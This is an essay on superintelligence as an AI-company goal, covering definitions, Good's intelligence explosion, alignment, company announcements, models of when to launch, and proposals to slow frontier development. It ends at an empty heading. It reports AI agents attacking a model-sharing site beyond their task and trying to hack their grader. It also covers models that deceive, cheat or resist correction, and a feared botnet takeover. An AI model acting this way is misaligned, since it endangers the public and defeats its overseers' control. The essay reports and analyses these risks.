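# Superintelligence as a Goal of AI Companies: What It Would Take to Benefit Humanity, and the Arguments For and Against

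## What superintelligence means and which companies are trying to build it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in virtually every field of thought. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have said they aim to build it, arguing that it could benefit science, health and prosperity. Critics respond that people might not be able to control it, or that a few firms alone would control it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because the companies do not all mean the same thing by "superintelligence".

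### The word and its neighbours

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition specifies only a level of ability, so a superintelligence could be one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they can't do many things that a person can do easily, such as hold a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the same definition in slightly different words.

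Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level below superintelligence, a system that roughly matches capable humans across most intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher than Bostrom's, since an ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually every task that people care about. The paper's working picture of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts' technology because they could otherwise build an ASI first and give it the problem.

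Behind this picture stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. For an agent π the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. They take from it only the idea that intelligence on this measure is a continuum, with no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.

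Bostrom's and DeepMind's thresholds for superintelligence differ enough to cause confusion. Bostrom would call a system a superintelligence if it could outthink every individual alive but not a whole research field working together, while the DeepMind researchers would not.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers a third term, "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take a person days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten or more times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Whether it counts as superintelligence depends on whether one considers a single copy or all of them together. A single copy would be near the top of the human range or a little above it, which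 is short of Bostrom's "much smarter", but the copies together might well meet DeepMind's standard.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument that machines would go far past the human level, rather than settle near it, is older than Bostrom's definition. The statistician I. J. Good made it in a paper that most writers date to 1965 (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass everything any human being does with the intellect. That includes designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

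Writers often omit that last clause. Gizmodo, for example, ends the quotation just before it, while *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the full sentence. The clause matters because Good did not oppose the project. He opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good's argument is a reason to expect this loop to happen, but it doesn't establish how fast, which depends on how each gain affects the next. If capability x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential, which is fast but leaves x finite at every date. If each gain also raises the proportional growth rate, as in dx/dt = kx², the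 solution starting from x₀ is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which approaches infinity as t approaches 1/(kx₀).

Hyperbolic growth would become infinite at a finite time, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with a 2005 book in which, according to Fortune (2026), he expected human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045. Genewein and colleagues accept that self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-curve. Nobody yet knows at what point those frictions would slow AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

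### Alignment and loss of control

The problem of making a machine "docile enough", as Good put it, now has its own research field, called alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. This is hard because engineers shape a modern model's behaviour by training it, rather than by writing its aims into it line by line. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

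Training an AI on human ratings is limited by how well the raters can judge its work. If a reviewer cannot follow a program well enough to spot its faults, she will rate programs highly when they look right to her, whether or not they are. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its techniques at the time "will not scale to superintelligence".

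Definitions of alignment also differ on whose wishes count. In 2023, OpenAI asked how to make superintelligent systems "follow human intent". Two years later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, defining alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems act "towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences against their long-term ones. Such a feed fails Altman's definition even though it may do exactly what its operator intends, and so could count as aligned by the ordinary definition.

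Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The obvious cause is misalignment. Many researchers expect that a capable system with aims of its own would resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching those aims. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* warned in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. People who cannot follow the reasons for a system's advice can only accept it on trust or reject it blindly, and neither gives them much control.

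### How the word became a company goal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began using the word publicly in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They favored building superintelligence because they expected it to lead to a much better world, and because they thought stopping it would be risky and difficult. Stopping it, they wrote, would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

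Six weeks later OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. In a footnote, OpenAI said it used "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, because it was unsure how fast the technology would advance and preferred to aim at the harder target. At this stage OpenAI used the word to describe a danger to prepare for at least as much as a product to sell. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

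In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). In the launch post, which Dataconomy (2024) reprinted, the founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and said their business model would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not define the product. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, explained superintelligence as AI systems smarter than humans, omitting Bostrom's "much" and "practically every field".

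By mid-2025 the largest companies were using similar language. "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company", Altman wrote of OpenAI that June in *The Gentle Singularity*. The essay doesn't define superintelligence either. Altman describes it as "a brain for the world" that would be cheap, widely available and highly personalised. He also calls the use of current AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is an early form of Good's loop with people still involved. Fortune reported that a year later he had begun to think about what should come after superintelligence.

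Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, brought its AI research together in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who leads the unit, joined from the data company Scale AI after Meta made an investment that PPC Land puts at $14.8 billion. *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July (Zuckerberg, 2025), promised a "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone" and contrasted it with AI that would replace "large swaths of society". Meta expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that can recognize what the wearer is doing. This description covers who would have the system, but not how capable it would have to be. An assistant in a pair of glasses could be very useful without outdoing the best humans at anything. Fortune (2025), covering the launch, called superintelligence "a vague term".

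Microsoft followed in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced systems that serve people and stay within set limits, many of them built for a particular problem such as medical diagnosis. A system built for one particular problem would not count as superintelligence under the DeepMind researchers' definition. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

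The remaining labs are harder to place. Genewein and colleagues treat superintelligence as a possible continuation of AI progress beyond AGI and map the routes to it, but their report does not commit Google to anything. Anthropic has usually used Amodei's term "powerful AI". Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe, and very capable AI would be the means. Musk uses the word "superintelligence" freely. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he credited "super intelligence" with a mathematical result that came from work with Claude. Readers can compare Claude with Bostrom's definition to judge whether the term fits.

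That result was a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A mathematician at Anthropic announced it in November 2026, and mathematicians were still checking it when Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports Wang's view that to greatly surpass humanity in every field, models still need domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, but no longer need more intelligence. Wang keeps Bostrom's standard for superintelligence but doesn't count what models still lack as intelligence. That is questionable, because Bostrom's list included general wisdom and social skills, and a proof in number theory, even a correct one, is poor evidence of either.

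People in Washington use the term even more loosely. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, Hammond applies it in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* to persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". Systems can meet that definition long before they meet Bostrom's. President Trump uses the word to mean simply AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People therefore learn very little from an announcement that superintelligence is near or already here unless the speaker says what a system must outperform to qualify.

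OpenAI has begun to treat superintelligence as a matter of degree. On 30 November 2026, in a statement by Altman and Brockman, the company called for limits on how smart such systems become relative to people. In his own post that day, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI, which had called itself a superintelligence research company first and foremost, now says it would rather never build a superintelligence than surrender human control.

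### What the promise presupposes

Whatever the companies mean by superintelligence, they justify trying to build it by arguing that it would benefit humanity. This argument holds only if five conditions are all met.

1. The benefits depend on intelligence, so that a shortage of it, more than a shortage of money, time, experiments or political will, is what now holds them back.
2. Developers can build a system that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all fields, and not merely in a few.
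3. Researchers can make the system safe in time, which means before it is capable enough to do irreparable harm.
4. Developers can afford to be careful, because a company that stops to check its work does not thereby hand the field to one that does not.
5. People keep control of the system and share its gains widely, instead of losing either to the machine or to the few who own it.

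## The case for building it soon

If those five conditions hold, superintelligence could end a great deal of suffering, and each year without it, people would die whom it might have saved. People who want to build it soon don't have to claim that it would be safe, only that beyond some point, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### What Amodei and Altman expect

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of the benefits. He considers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought in 2024 might come as early as 2026. His main prediction is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time.

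He bases this on how biology has advanced. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year arguably accounts for more than half of all progress. Many of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thinks that talent matters more than money or luck, because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Millions of AI researchers might therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Amodei is less sure about a hundred times, since experiments on cells and animals can only go so fast. He admits that many biologists are more sceptical about what AI can do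 for their field.

From this he derives several guesses. Doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. Cancer cases and deaths would fall by 95% or more. Alzheimer's disease would become preventable, although existing damage might be very hard to reverse. The human lifespan would double to about 150 years, and new treatments might then arrive quickly enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want. Amodei calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy also nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often of children, whereas the next would require slowing ageing itself. The trend is therefore weak evidence that lifespans will double again.

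He applies the same reasoning to the brain and expects cures or very effective treatments for depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. Conditions that involve the brain's structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, may be harder to treat.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments would remain. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. It would probably take all ten, since at that rate the $2,000 per person he starts from would grow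 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten.

Altman's predictions are broader and less specific about medicine. He thinks intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, with the cost of intelligence falling to near the cost of the electricity it uses. AI might do a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. Robots could build more robots, as well as factories and data centres. By 2035 people might be starting to colonize space or connecting their brains directly to computers. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but Altman expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before.

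Altman's essay proposes solving alignment first and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was reassuring readers about an outcome that is far from the default. Amodei has warned about the dangers at more length. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote a sequel to his essay in January 2026 because he feared that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong.

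### Protection from other catastrophes

Supporters also argue that superintelligence would make humanity safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that an aligned system could help counter new bioweapons, advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war. If so, forgoing superintelligence also has risks, because humanity would remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and whatever dangerous technologies come next.

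The argument is strongest for pandemics. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. An AI system that could design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, and help test and produce it, could save millions of lives. But much of the same knowledge would help someone design a pathogen. Bostrom himself thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because weapons can spread while new medicines are still in clinical trials.

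The case for building superintelligence soon is weaker when the danger is nuclear war, which remains possible even though every government knows how terrible it would be. Better advice might prevent a miscalculation or help rivals find an agreement that neither had thought of. But Amodei, though optimistic about medicine, sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He wants a coalition of democracies to get powerful AI first, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperate. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent this way might act before that happened. The effect of superintelligence on the risk of war would therefore depend on who was building it and how others reacted.

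### What a year's delay costs

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. The numbers are illustrative. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, roughly the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, and that the only danger is that it kills everyone. Waiting a year then costs 60 million lives. If the year's safety work lowers the risk of extinction by Δ, it saves Δ × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

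Δ = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%

So, counting only people now alive, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents every death | 0.73 |
| It prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 |
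| It prevents every death, but those it saves live only 10 more years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.18 |
| It prevents every death and stops ageing, so that everyone has an equally long life ahead | 0.73 |
| It prevents every death, and 100 billion future people count as well | 0.06 |
| All the people who could ever live count, on Bostrom's 2003 estimate | less than 0.0000001 |

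A reduction of 0.73 percentage points is harder to achieve when the initial risk from superintelligence is small. If the risk is 20%, a year of safety research needs to remove just under a twenty-fifth of it, but if the risk is 1%, it needs to remove almost three quarters. People who think the danger is small therefore have reason to hurry, if they count only existing lives. People who think it is large have reason to wait as long as safety research is making some progress, though nobody knows how much risk a year of that research removes.

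Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent. Suppose these carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A year of safety work would then have to reduce the risk from AI by an additional 0.1 percentage points to offset that danger. This adds little to the figure in the first row of the table, but it is a million times the figure in the last row. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the case for speed depends almost entirely on the size of this background risk and whether superintelligence would reduce it.

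### Why Bostrom has argued for both safety and speed

The last row of the table comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that around 10¹⁰ people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. This sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

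Bostrom instead concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being, no matter whose, should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilization that started 10 million years late would lose about 1% of a billion-year future, and a smaller share of a longer one, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

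In the same paper, Bostrom noted that this doesn't follow on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction is terrible because it cuts short the lives of existing people, and the trillions who would never be born don't add to the loss. But existing people will also die if nobody cures ageing in time. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and in 2003 Bostrom did not say which outweighs the other.

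His 2026 paper works it out, and often favours speed. The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Most of us probably fall somewhere between the two views. We care a good deal about people alive now, but would also think it a tragedy if they were the last. Even modest concern for later generations favours caution, as the table row with 100 billion future people shows.

### How long to wait

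Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His first model has only two options, launching it now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

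(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would still be 33%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how people value the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, a discount rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit in this simple model falls to about 44%. He also allows for people who value extra years less and less as life gets longer, and uses health economics studies to estimate the strength of that preference. But those studies are about ordinary lifespans, so they may be of little help in estimating how much risk people would accept to live to 1,000.

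The real choice is usually between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom adds safety research to the model. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. The launch date that maximizes expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the term in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50%, and safety work that removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives an immediate launch, because waiting achieves so little. At 10% a year the best delay is about nine years, and at 90% it is 20 months, since most of the danger is gone by then. The longest waits come from safety work that is slow but still worth having.

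These delays are too short, because Bostrom's death rate is too high for this purpose. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years, and their risk rises steeply only in old age, so a short delay would cause far fewer deaths than the model predicts. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the formula gives a delay of eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.73%, it gives nearly twelve years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but it is probably more accurate than eight months.

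A more elaborate version of the model depends less on the death rate. It splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has AGI and safety research advances at a moderate pace. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not deployed it widely. Because they can study the real system and use it in their research, Bostrom assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Even if deaths before launch became very rare, the best pause would lengthen only moderately at a 3% discount rate, because most of the safety gains come early.

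This result depends on safety research going much better once AGI exists, and on somebody being able to stop at that point. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates current leads at a few months. He also warns that attempts to pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. Some supporters of speed add that others will build superintelligence anyway, but that argument is about competition and would apply even if the benefits were small.

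Bostrom also argues that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without AGI, it might be best to wait 50 years, until the risk was very low. Most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. Such a breakthrough might come from AI systems weaker than AGI, which weakens the case for building superintelligence soon. The more of Amodei's medical programme developers could achieve with narrower tools, the less people would lose by waiting for the rest.

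Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a policy recommendation. In a note at the top of an online version, he stressed that the paper leaves out important factors, including the view that avoiding extinction matters most.

### Growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off, but started from economic growth. He told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet, and potentially "more dangerous than nuclear weapons". In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, and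 the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

A simplified version shows why. Let c be yearly consumption per person and u(c) the well-being it provides. AI raises consumption by a proportion g each year and carries an extinction risk of δ each year. If the planner cares only about how well off people will be at the end and whether they will be alive to enjoy it, another year is worth the risk as long as

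g · c · u′(c) > δ · u(c)

The left side is the extra well-being from a year's growth, and the right side is the chance of extinction that year times the well-being extinction would destroy. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and each further increase in consumption may matter less to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 10%, δ is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If u is logarithmic, as in the first model Jones presented in a May 2023 lecture for Princeton's Markus' Academy economics series, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of killing them all. If each doubling instead adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

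Longer life changes the calculation because it doesn't lose value the way consumption does. A very rich person may have little use for another million dollars but still want another ten years. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, and each year counted equally, expected years of life would rise despite any one-off extinction risk below 50%, even if the extra wealth were worth nothing. The humanitarian case therefore depends much more on the cures Amodei describes than on the abundance Altman describes, because people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for faster growth alone.

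In Jones's model, the yearly risk is fixed, so stopping doesn't make the technology safer to use later. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is best in some cases.

### Whether the beneficiaries would agree

Most of humanity would have no say in whether a company launches a superintelligence, whereas a patient can refuse an operation. Supporters can reply that nobody has agreed to a delay either. Someone with terminal cancer may well want a faster timetable, and a pause would impose healthier people's preferences on them. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch than his basic model does.

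This shows that delay also needs a justification, but it doesn't make the two choices equivalent. Disease will kill the cancer patient whether or not anyone builds AI, whereas a failed launch would kill healthy people who could otherwise expect to live for decades. Doctors sometimes operate without consent in an emergency because they can't ask the patient, but most of the people who would bear the risk of superintelligence can be asked.

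We also can't infer people's answers from their life expectancy. At 58, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has more to gain from speed than most people under Bostrom's argument, but he calls the position "abhorrent" and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Averages also hide how gains and losses are distributed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would still satisfy the inequality behind the 97% limit, because the average life would be slightly longer.

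## The case for building it slowly and within limits

Some of the people who expect most from superintelligence now want the industry to build it more slowly. Amodei, who gave the fullest account of the benefits, has called for a slower pace since September 2026. Suleyman wants narrower systems, and OpenAI wants a limit on how far any system gets ahead of people. None has given up the goal. They help run companies that would have to obey the limits, so they know what is practical but have a financial interest in the details.

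### Narrower systems

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "in perpetuity", and that every lab, start-up and government would have to succeed. He has met no developer or safety researcher who can explain how to guarantee that. So he proposes building systems that are easier to contain, designed for particular problems and with real restrictions on what they can do by themselves. He expects this to bring almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks.

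His main example is medical diagnosis. Each issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* includes a difficult case for readers to diagnose. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of these cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. A tool like this could help many patients without running a laboratory or writing its own successor, and a doctor can still decide what to do with its advice.

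But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Its medical skill comes largely from those models. A company that wants to improve such a tool therefore has a reason to train a better general model, which brings back the danger Suleyman hopes to avoid. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and can do little else, is a better example of a narrow system that is safe because of what it can't do.

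Suleyman also defines his category loosely. He says only that humanist systems "tend towards the domain specific", but the first application he describes is a general assistant, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and feel supported. He concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. In that case, Microsoft's restraint would make its own products safer but do little about anyone else's.

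### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Amodei. The think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking that each side follows them.

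Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that it was time, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

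He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of the models of that period was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. Bostrom's case for going quickly to AGI and then pausing similarly assumes that extra time is more useful once researchers have more capable models to study.

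Amodei told CNN that when Anthropic looks back at how a model learned to misbehave, it finds that it had accidentally included training tasks that rewarded cheating or hacking (reported in Mint's *World has to work together*). With more time, developers could find and remove such tasks before training. They could also test models for longer and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

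Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk. By the simple calculation, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by 0.73 percentage points, so two years would have to lower it by about 1.5 points. He gives no figure to compare with that. But the delay he wants should do less harm than the one in the calculation, because companies would keep training models, and doctors and scientists would keep getting better tools, only more slowly.

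The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Banks sometimes have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working in their offices. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

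The last step is the hardest, partly because Amodei wants to combine it with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The restrictions would preserve the American lead, which he thinks leaves room to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto Romero, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance.

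### Five principles and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for an American law. With details from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, they are:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
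2. Independent testers examine the models, and a government authority can block any that it considers unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to develop a more capable one.
5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models' capabilities further.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may soon be able to. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped make the next, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait.

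A simple model shows what a wait could do. Take the equation for hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², in which capability x becomes infinite at a finite date, and choose k so that this takes a year. With a waiting period of length w, researchers can use only the models that existed at time t − w, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = k · x(t − w)²

Capability now stays finite at every date, because growth at any time depends only on models that are at least w old. It can still grow extremely fast, as the table shows for a capability that was constant at 1 until the starting date.

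| Waiting period | Capability after one year | Time until capability reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 12 months |
| 14 days | About 7 | 16 months |
| 60 days | 3.4 | 24 months |
| 90 days | 2.9 | 28 months |

AI research also needs chips and experiments, which would slow it with or without a law, so these results are not forecasts. But they suggest that a fixed wait postpones runaway growth without preventing it. In this model, a 90-day wait delays it by about 16 months, and a 14-day wait by about four months. To keep growth slow for longer, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as models improved, or companies would have to stop at the safety thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle.

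Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, although it may use the model for safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that two weeks is much shorter than the wait he wants Congress to require.

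Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

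Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic makes a year's worth of its former progress in six months, and a six-week delay would offset less than a quarter of the six months saved.

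### A limit on how far AI gets ahead of people

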